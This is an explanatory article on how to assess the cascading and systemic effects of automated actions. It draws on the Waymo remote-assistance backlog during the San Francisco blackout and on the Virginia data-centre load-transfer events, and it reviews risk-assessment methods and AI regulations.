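# How to assess the second-order and systemic effects of automated actions

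## How a harmless automated action can add to systemic risk

An automated action is a step that software or a machine takes without a person deciding each time, such as a backup generator starting, a bank's software blocking a payment, or a driverless taxi stopping at a junction. Engineers and regulators mostly judge such actions one at a time and ask whether the machine does its own job safely. Some actions pass that test but still cause problems when there are many of them, because they rely on the same staff or supplier, respond to the same signal, or each use a little of a shared resource. Assessing second-order and systemic effects means looking for such problems, preferably before they happen. The methods come from accident investigation, mathematical modelling, field measurement and stress testing.

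### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the affected streets. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and usually continue without help, but occasionally a car asks the company's Remote Assistance team to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's 23 December post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It also acknowledges that "a concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog and slow replies, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

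In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that the first signals failed at about noon and that for some time its cars had no notable difficulty with them. At around 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, and over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. It also reported at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand.

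*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed for the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, describes how other people were affected that same evening. An ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. A public transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the call time on hold.

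### How the line of waiting cars grows

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anything breaking. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive only 10. Then the lights fail across the city and 90 requests a minute arrive, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 600 ÷ 60 = 10 minutes to reach a person. If demand then falls back to 10 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 50 cars a minute and takes another 12 minutes to clear.

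A lasting line forms only when demand exceeds 60 requests a minute. Half as many cars in the same blackout would send 45, with almost no delay. Doubling the fleet raises the delay to ten minutes. This fits Waymo's account of its own system. The company wrote that it set up the confirmation check during its early deployment, that the check had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting the check "to match our current scale".

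The sum leaves out two opposing effects. A waiting car sends no new requests, so in a real fleet the flow of requests falls as more cars get stuck. But a stuck car also blocks the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis in the pictures from that day were blocking other robotaxis. He also suggested, labeling it speculation, that poor sorting of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce.

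It is hard to tell how closely the invented queue matches the real one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one person for roughly 43 cars, but that figure is from February 2026, not the night of the blackout. At a city hearing in March, the company's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

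Goodall (2024) had identified the weakness 17 months earlier, in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*. He used the Erlang C formula, with which call centres choose their staffing. It gives the probability that a caller must wait, based on the number of staff and the average load *A* = λ/μ, where λ is the rate at which calls arrive and μ the rate at which one person can answer them. Goodall estimated that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours. He then considered what would happen if a whole city needed help at once. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment, nearly eight for each of those operators.

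The formula fails here because it assumes that callers ring independently of one another, and a blackout makes them ring together. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a remote support centre where requests arrive in large batches and the number of staff grows in proportion to batch size. Its batches come from splitting one car's question into many small tasks for many people, rather than from a blackout, though it names disasters as another source. It also finds remote staff far more efficient than a safety driver in every car. That efficiency comes from sharing staff across the fleet, which also exposes the whole fleet to a surge in requests.

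Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service sooner, Fortune (2025) reported. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle. Early suspension reduces the number of cars that send requests to the queue, while giving cars more independence reduces how often each one sends a request but makes it somewhat less cautious at each junction.

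Waymo has mostly taken the second approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and it gets an internal alert when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. These fixes address power cuts, but ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations.

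### Terms

The blackout supplies an instance of each term that an assessment of this kind needs.

| Term | Meaning | In the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effect | What an action does directly to its user or target | A passenger sits in a car that waits for an answer |
| Second-order effect | What follows when people or systems react to an action, or when many such actions add up | Requests pile up, and an ambulance loses 40 minutes |
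| Shared dependency | A supplier, model, component or resource on which many otherwise separate parties rely | Traffic lights and Waymo's own depots lose power from the same grid; all the cars turn to one remote team |
| Cascade | A sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely | Dark signals bring requests, slow answers strand cars, and stranded cars block others |
| Systemic risk | The risk that a whole system, such as a grid, a market or a public service, fails or degrades, as opposed to one part of it | Traffic and emergency response slow down across a large part of the city |

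"Second-order" describes how an effect arises, regardless of its size. The first-order effect of a cautious pause is that a passenger loses a few minutes, much less time than the ambulance lost.

### Four mechanisms

Machines of similar design respond to the same signal at the same moment. When power returns to a street after a cut, the fridges and air conditioners all start at once, and demand surges. On an ordinary evening they switch on and off at different times, so the street draws far less current at any one moment. Each start is normal, and testing a single fridge would not reveal the surge. Data centres can cause a sudden drop in demand instead, when one disturbance makes many of them disconnect from the grid at once.

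A shared dependency can fail even when all the devices that rely on it are sound. Goodall noted that, as of 2020, Alphabet and Apple controlled nearly all of the market for navigation software. Transport agencies routinely send road closures to mapping services automatically, so one mistaken closure could turn away drivers who have nothing in common except their navigation software. Monoculture, the use of one algorithm, model or design by most parties in a field, creates the same risk. One dependency can also rely on another. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Enlarging the remote team would not help cars that cannot reach it.

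Failures can also spread through load when the rest of a system lacks the spare capacity to absorb it. Suppose an online shop runs on three servers, each at 70 per cent of capacity, and one stops. Software automatically sends that server's visitors to the other two, as designed. This raises the load on each to 105 per cent of capacity, and both slow down or stop. If the servers had been running at 60 per cent, the other two would have reached 90 per cent and the shop would have stayed open.

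Small effects can accumulate without any failure or emergency. A robotaxi that drives empty to its next passenger uses a little road space and a little tyre rubber. Hatlestad (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them without a passenger. Hatlestad, a climate campaigner who wants a fee on empty miles, gives no figure for ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between fares. Her figure therefore shows that the empty miles add up, but not how many of them human drivers would have driven anyway.

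In San Francisco, these mechanisms worked together. The cars met dark signals at the same time, sent requests to the same remote team, and got in one another's way. Years of fleet growth had also used up the spare capacity in a procedure the company had designed for fewer cars.

### Why the effects are hard to see

The people harmed are often not the operator's customers. The ambulance patient and the dispatcher on hold had not ordered a robotaxi, so a rider satisfaction survey would have missed both. Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) observed that crash statistics miss such people too, because they do not count blocked emergency vehicles or bike lanes.

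Some effects appear only at scale, so a successful pilot gives little reassurance. SFMTA asked for emergency planning duties that grow with fleet size, arguing that systemic risk does too. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

Delay also hides effects. Five hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests. The city received most of its reports about Waymo cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the company had suspended service, because ending new rides does not clear a car that is already stuck. Over a longer period, complaints about stalled driverless cars rose after June 2024, when Waymo took safety monitors out of its taxis. An agency has no baseline for such incidents until it records them in their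 own category, and the transport agency eventually had to create one, "Driverless Car Incidents", according to Futurism's *Beta Tested*.

The operator's own log may contain no errors. A car that stops, requests help, waits and drives on has followed its rules, and most of the 1,593 stops ended that way. In its filing, Waymo maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's proceeding. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that a company representative, speaking about the backlog of requests at the March hearing, conceded that "we did not perform well". On the night of the event, much of the news came to Waymo from outside the company. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car that was blocking a fire engine, and the message that all locations were clear came at 8:24 pm.

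Outside records also have gaps. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A single earlier Saturday is a weak baseline, and the agency acknowledged that it could not cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the blackout. It also thought its count was too low, because staff in an emergency do their work first and write reports later. Waymo's detailed data on where and how long each car stopped would help settle these questions, but the company claims the data is confidential.

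### Good effects count too

Second-order effects can also be beneficial, and the beneficial ones are just as easy to overlook. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in comparable places. Steinke (2026), in *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, cited the result while arguing for caution, and added the researchers' warning that federal crash reporting needs improvement. The direct benefit goes to the people who are not hurt. If the finding holds, there is also a second-order benefit, because an avoided crash needs no ambulance or police officer and closes no lane. An assessment should count those savings alongside the ambulance's 40 minutes.

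Shared software makes a fleet of self-driving cars hesitate together, but it also lets the company correct every car with one update, which nobody can do for a city of human drivers.

A fleet could save ambulances time on every ordinary day but delay them severely during an earthquake, the case Koopman raised after the blackout. A single yearly balance would hide that delay, so an assessment has to report ordinary days and the worst day separately.

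## What standard risk assessment covers and what it leaves out

A company that automates a task usually assesses the risks first. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, describes the usual steps. The company sets the scope of the assessment and the criteria for an acceptable risk. It identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely each event is and how bad the consequences would be, and evaluates the results against its criteria. It then treats the risks that are too high, for example by changing the design or adding a safeguard. It monitors the outcome and repeats the cycle when conditions change.

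An assessment can exclude systemic effects as soon as its scope is set. An operator that sets the scope as "the car's behaviour at junctions" will examine sensors, brakes and the rules for dark signals, but not the workload of its remote support team. The definition of risk narrows the assessment further. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. A delayed ambulance counts if keeping roads clear for emergency vehicles is one of the operator's objectives, or if the operator expects to lose its permit over the delay.

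The guideline's definition of "consequence" includes a note that consequences can escalate through cascading and cumulative effects, and the guideline lists complexity and connectivity among the factors to analyse. However, it gives no method for measuring any of these. Assessors take their methods from other standards and handbooks, and four techniques are especially common.

### Four common techniques

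A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the hazard's priority. They might classify a pause at a dark signal as "frequent" and "negligible", which is a low or medium priority in many matrices.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a list of parts or steps. For each one, the assessor writes down how it could fail and what would follow, then scores severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time) from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number.

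A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Suppose a car gets stuck at a junction for five minutes only when the signal is dark and the remote team is slow to reply. If the signal is dark on 1 crossing in 1,000 and 1 reply in 100 is slow, multiplying gives 1 stuck car in 100,000 crossings. This is valid only if slow replies are no more common when signals are dark, but in a citywide blackout they are far more common. If half of all replies are slow whenever a signal is dark, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000, fifty times higher. A fault tree can represent this link, but the analyst has to know about it and add it.

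In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group of specialists goes through a design section by section and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Chemical engineers developed the method for pipes and vessels, where "more pressure" or "no flow" prompts the group to think of causes and consequences. The method would suit a remote support line well, because "more requests" would quickly lead the group to consider what could make many cars send requests at once. A group that studied only the car would apply the guide words to speed, distance and braking, and would probably not consider this.

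### An FMEA row for one car

The table below applies FMEA to a robotaxi that asks for confirmation at a dark signal. All the scores are illustrative. The unit of analysis, the thing whose risk the assessor scores, is one car in the middle column and the whole fleet in the right-hand column.

| Entry | One car | The fleet in a citywide blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The reply comes late | Requests arrive faster than staff can answer them |
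| Effect | A passenger loses a few minutes | Stopped cars block junctions and emergency vehicles |
| Severity | 2 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | 1 | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 8 | 126 |

For one car, the priority number is 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 out of a possible 1,000, which would put the failure near the bottom of any list of improvements. Each score is reasonable. Severity is 2 because the failure affects only the passenger. Occurrence is 4 because a given car seldom meets a dark signal and a slow reply at the same time. Detection is 1 because the software records every request, so a late reply cannot go unnoticed.

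For the fleet, severity rises to 9 because stopped cars can delay an ambulance. Occurrence falls to 2 because citywide blackouts are rare. Detection worsens to 7 because tests with a few cars would not reveal the backlog. The product of the three ratings is about 16 times higher, although the cars and their software are the same.

Multiplying the one-car score by the number of cars would not give the fleet's score. Suppose 1,000 cars each wait for a late reply once a year. The waits could be spread over the year, about three a day across the city, or all fall on one evening. The occurrence score is the same either way, because it is a rate per car and doesn't reflect timing.

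In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a lookup table that gives more weight to severity. The table helps with rare, severe failures. The one-car row would still be in the lowest class, because its severity is only 2.

An FMEA can include the fleet column. Engineers write FMEAs for whole systems, and one who expected a surge in requests could add the entry in a few minutes. FMEA is much less helpful to an assessor who doesn't expect the surge, because the form starts from a list of parts and takes their failures one at a time. Systems-theoretic process analysis, a newer method that starts from control and feedback between parts, is meant to fill that gap.

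### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Safety engineers have studied joint failures for half a century. A backup is useful only if it does not fail together with the part it backs up. When one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to the Reactor Safety Study, which American nuclear regulators published in 1975. Several more guidelines followed between 1989 and 2007, and the models are now routine. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, describes the alpha-factor model as one of the standard ones at US nuclear plants. It estimates separately how often two, three or more parts fail together.

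The simpler beta-factor model needs only one extra number. Let *p* be the probability that a part fails when someone needs it, and β the fraction of those failures whose cause strikes all the similar parts at once. A shared failure then has probability β*p*. The remaining failures, with probability (1 − β)*p* for each part, are independent, so all *n* parts fail separately with probability ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ. The chance of losing all *n* parts is roughly the sum of the two:

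P ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If three parts each fail 1 time in 100, independently of each other, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. With β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.001 and the separate term is about 0.0000007. The total is about 0.001, a thousand times the figure for independent parts.

Adding more backups barely changes this result. With six parts instead of three, the term for separate failures almost vanishes, but the term for shared failures stays at 0.001. Engineers who use the model therefore try to reduce β, for instance by choosing a backup of a different design or giving it its own power supply.

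Common-cause failure analysis is a strong reply to the charge that standard methods treat parts as independent. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) describes a common-cause failure as the combination of a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that exposes several parts to it, such as a common design, location or maintenance procedure. In San Francisco, the dark traffic signals were the shared cause, and identical software and a single remote team coupled the cars. An assessor trained to ask what the cars had in common would have had a good chance of spotting the problem.

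### Where the beta factor comes from

Engineers normally estimate β from failure records. If plant operators have logged 200 pump failures, and 20 of them came from causes that affected all the similar pumps at once, β is about 0.1. This method requires a long failure history, knowledge of which parts belong to the same group, and a design that stays the same long enough for old records to still apply.

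An assessor of a new technology seldom has such records. Suppose an operator has seen five failures, none shared. That record is still compatible with a β of 0.45, because the chance of five separate failures in a row would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. The next software update may make all five cases irrelevant. The group of systems that can fail together may also extend across companies that do not exchange failure logs.

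Shorthill and colleagues lacked such data for digital controls in nuclear reactors, so they scored β by judgement. Their example is a system that shuts down a reactor and includes eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. The assessor grades eight features of the design, including the diversity of the software, the similarity of its inputs, testing and safety culture. Each grade carries a weight, and the weights add up to β. For the simultaneous failure of all eight processors, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software.

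Nobody measured either number. About four-fifths of the software score comes from two grades, one for identical code and one for similar inputs. The researchers chose the software weights themselves and widened the permitted range of β to 0.001 to 0.999. They also gave the pair of processors within each division its own software β of 0.568. Together the two values account for 99.7 per cent of software failures, which leaves almost no chance that one processor's software fails alone. The researchers expected shared failures to dominate in identical programs, which is plausible, but the same expectation guided their choice of weights, so the result cannot confirm it.

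The choice of β matters a great deal. In the next table, three parts each fail 1 time in 100, and only β changes.

| β | Chance that all three parts fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.045 (the hardware score above) | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.429 (the software score above) | about 1 in 230 |

Once β is above zero, the estimated risk rises almost in proportion to it, so an assessor who guesses a β ten times too low will report a risk about ten times too low.

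The beta-factor model also covers only parts that fail, which is narrower than systemic risk. Most of the cars in San Francisco worked as designed. An analyst could define a late reply as a failure, but would still need a model of the queue to find out when replies become late. The beta-factor model also leaves out slow accumulation, such as the wear and congestion from empty miles, because nothing fails.

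### How reliable the methods are

Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. When more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

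Even a risk matrix with only two levels on each side can give a lower rating to the hazard with the higher expected loss. Suppose likelihood and severity are scored from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both and gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is high on severity and gets a medium rating, although its expected loss is only 0.065. Automated actions often fit this pattern, since the everyday ones are very frequent and nearly harmless.

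*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes an example from Cox's work in which small effects add up. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the small leak's severity would count as negligible, so its overall score would be only medium. Yet the small leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. The severity rating applies to a single spill, just as the FMEA row above applies to a single car.

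Cox's mathematical argument shows what can go wrong with a matrix, but not how often real assessors go wrong. He noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and recommended using them with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Matrices remain popular. A review summarised by JPT, an oil industry magazine, found 68 technical papers from 2000 onwards that promoted risk matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. The reviewers studied 30 of them after removing repeated examples.

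Between 1998 and 2001, the European ASSURANCE project tested complete risk analyses by having seven teams separately assess the same plant, a store that supplied ammonia to a fertiliser factory. The teams came from government bodies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy. They all had the same documents and site visit, and they agreed on eleven accident scenarios to analyse. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the results.

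The teams' estimates differed widely. For a break in the connection between an ammonia truck and its unloading arm, the estimated frequency ranged from about once in 480 years to once in 6.7 million years, a 14,000-fold difference. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the estimated distance at which the gas could still kill about one person in a hundred ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner deciding where to allow houses would have drawn a very different zone depending on which team did the work.

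Lauridsen and colleagues traced much of the spread to analysts' ordinary choices. The teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same database. They included different causes of failure and counted different lengths of pipe, and some ignored that a pipe was in use for only part of the year.

The six teams that estimated probabilities still agreed well on the order of the scenarios. All six rated the sudden rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail. It ranked the same rupture among the most likely events, because few safeguards protected against it, and the team did not estimate how strong each one was.

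Standard methods therefore seem better at ranking hazards than at measuring them, at least among teams that share an approach. This finding comes from a single exercise in which seven teams assessed one plant. Nobody knows the true accident frequencies, so the project measured agreement rather than accuracy. The teams' own uncertainty estimates would probably be a poor guide to how much their results differ. In an earlier European exercise that Lauridsen and colleagues mention, individual teams reported error ranges much narrower than the differences between teams.

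Ammonia storage is also fairly easy to assess. Lauridsen and colleagues judged the physical processes to be well understood, with few exceptions, and engineers have long collected failure rates for pipes and tanks. There is little reason to expect assessments of a new automated service to agree more closely.

The project also recorded that, when choosing scenarios to study in detail, most teams excluded everything in the lowest consequence category, however often it might happen. For a store whose main danger is a cloud of toxic gas, this saves time and leaves out little of importance, and every team identified the most important hazards. The same rule applied to automated actions would exclude a car's pause at a dark traffic signal before anyone had considered how many cars might pause at once.

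### AI rules and frameworks

Svetlova (2022) reviewed this field in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* and concluded that professional codes, industrial standards and the ethics literature on AI had neglected systemic risks. Several documents published since then cover wider effects, but mostly from the perspective of one company with one system or model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its examples of harm include damage to the financial system, supply chains and natural resources. A 2024 companion document on generative AI names algorithmic monocultures as a risk that extends beyond any single system or organisation. Neither document gives a company a procedure for measuring a risk that depends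 mostly on what other companies choose to use. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity programmes.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is an international guide to AI impact assessments. An organisation that follows it documents the foreseeable effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and society, including the effects of misuse and failure. But each assessment covers only one AI system, so two companies could each complete a good assessment without discovering that they depend on the same model.

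The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than is common in finance or engineering. The term applies to general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into many products. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps).

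Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that this definition wrongly ties systemic risk to the abilities of a single model. Research on finance locates systemic risk in the interactions between institutions. Under the Act, a small model embedded in critical infrastructure could cause widespread disruption and still fall outside the definition. A model could also lose its systemic-risk status when a more advanced one appears, even though its uses and dangers have not changed. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the duties to a few large models, such as sparing small firms the cost, but would prefer the Act to state such limits openly and separately from the definition of systemic risk.

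A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. Providers that sign and follow it benefit from a presumption that they meet the parts of the Act it covers. The code specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Joint failure in ordinary use, such as thousands of businesses losing the same model at once, is not one of the four specified risks. Providers must look for other risks too, and the code lists features that make a risk more serious, including speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. Hacker and colleagues doubt that risks outside the four will get much attention in practice.

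The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks in four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. The assessment must consider the design of recommender systems, which can spread a harmful post quickly and widely. Hacker and colleagues consider this law the better of the two on systemic risk because it covers older technology as well as the newest and does not require a risk to affect the market.

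The two laws overlap where a platform builds an AI model into its service, as search engines now do. Under a recital of the AI Act, such a platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties through its Digital Services Act assessment, unless significant risks emerge that this assessment does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and the platform together. A model's error becomes a different kind of problem when a recommender system shows it to millions of people, and assessing either the model or the platform alone would not reveal that problem.

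The EU's systemic-risk duties have applied to large platforms since 2023 and to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Another part of the AI Act requires risk management for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. An amending law postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Neither set of systemic-risk duties would cover a robotaxi fleet, even in a European city, because a fleet is neither a general-purpose model nor an online platform.

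The wider regulatory approach resembles the ISO 31000 cycle. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act and three sets of British rules, on online content, data protection and financial services. Under all four, a company is expected to identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failures and improve the safeguards. A company that buys in its AI may be unable to identify the risks, because its suppliers may not disclose the ones they know about, or may not know that they have created any. Other risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until the system is in use. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators need to regulate the supply chain itself, as financial regulators have begun to do with critical suppliers.

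## Evidence from incident investigations

An incident investigation works backwards from a failure, using logs, equipment settings and interviews to find out how it happened. Unlike the risk assessments described above, it doesn't require anyone to have imagined the dangerous combination of events beforehand. Two sudden drops in electricity demand in Virginia are a useful test of the method, because investigators explained the first well, yet a larger one followed two years later.

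### The Virginia load transfer of July 2024

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which have batteries and generators to take over when the grid supply falters. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor (a device that protects a power line from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a lasting short circuit. About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disconnected from the grid, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Grid operators had not expected this loss of demand. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a January 2025 review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs what happened.

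Many faults on overhead lines last only a moment, such as when a branch touches a wire, so power lines switch off and then automatically try to switch on again, which engineers call reclosing. This line made three attempts from each end. Because the arrestor stayed broken, each attempt renewed the short circuit, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage to 25–40 per cent of normal. The line's protection detected and cleared the fault correctly every time.

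The data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, disconnected them from the grid and moved them to backup power. In many designs, batteries carry the load through a voltage dip and return it to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Other sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and their staff usually have to switch back by hand. Some sites also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup and stay there until someone reconnects them.

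About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to how reclosing and dip counting interacted. Each rule makes sense by itself, since reclosing restores a line quickly and counting protects computers from an unstable supply, but together they turned one broken part into a large loss of demand. In the timings NERC published, no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would not have triggered.

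### The larger transfer of July 2026

At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in the same region. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presented the first findings of PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, DC, and of the local utility, Dominion Energy. Dominion suspected that poorly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The line's protection again worked as designed and cleared each fault within a twentieth of a second (three cycles of the alternating current).

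In Dominion's timeline, 2,970 MW of demand left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 MW left 67 seconds later. PJM explained the second drop as a result of the first, which would make the event a cascade. When a large amount of demand disappears, less power flows through the network and the voltage rises. In PJM's account, the high voltage then led more data centres to switch to backup.

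The preliminary records leave some doubt about that sequence. The second drop came ten seconds after the line's last attempt to reclose, which may have caused another dip. PJM's readings also show that demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second drop in Dominion's timeline. PJM and Dominion were still reviewing the conflicting measurements in August and had not established whether dip counting was responsible again. PJM attributed the transfer to weak "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

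In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that "no individual setting was wrong". Moving to batteries costs an owner almost nothing, while an interruption to the computers costs a great deal, so cautious settings are sensible for each building. The industry then copied its designs from campus to campus. In common-cause failure terms, the shared design coupled sites that were otherwise unconnected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, was more critical, saying the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early.

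### Why the totals differ and what the grid absorbed

Reports of the 2026 event give several totals, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4,069 MW | The two drops in Dominion's timeline, added together |
| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone between 7:56 and 7:57 |
| 3,779 MW | The fall in demand across PJM's whole grid over 65 seconds |
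| 3,928 MW | PJM's peak "area control error", a measure of surplus power |

Adding the two drops could overstate the loss if some sites had returned to the grid before others left. PJM's total includes homes, offices and factories in other states, where demand was also changing. The control error started at −246 MW, so it moved by 4,174 MW in total. PJM and Dominion rounded the loss to about 3,800 MW. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the "more than 3 GW" that PJM first announced.

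The grid withstood the loss. Its frequency, normally 60 hertz, peaked at 60.092, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM reduced generation and brought its control error back within limits in nine minutes, within the 30 allowed. Automatic equipment and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which normally support it. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, though Henry, chief engineer at the Texas regional reliability body, noted that recovery took longer than usual.

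### What regulators have required since

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first event. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), its working group concluded in a March 2026 white paper that existing standards and industry practice were inadequate for such loads. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, with replies due by 3 August. Among other things, it asked grid planners to collect data centres' protection settings. However, an alert is not an enforceable standard, as the energy analyst Brandon Owens pointed out.

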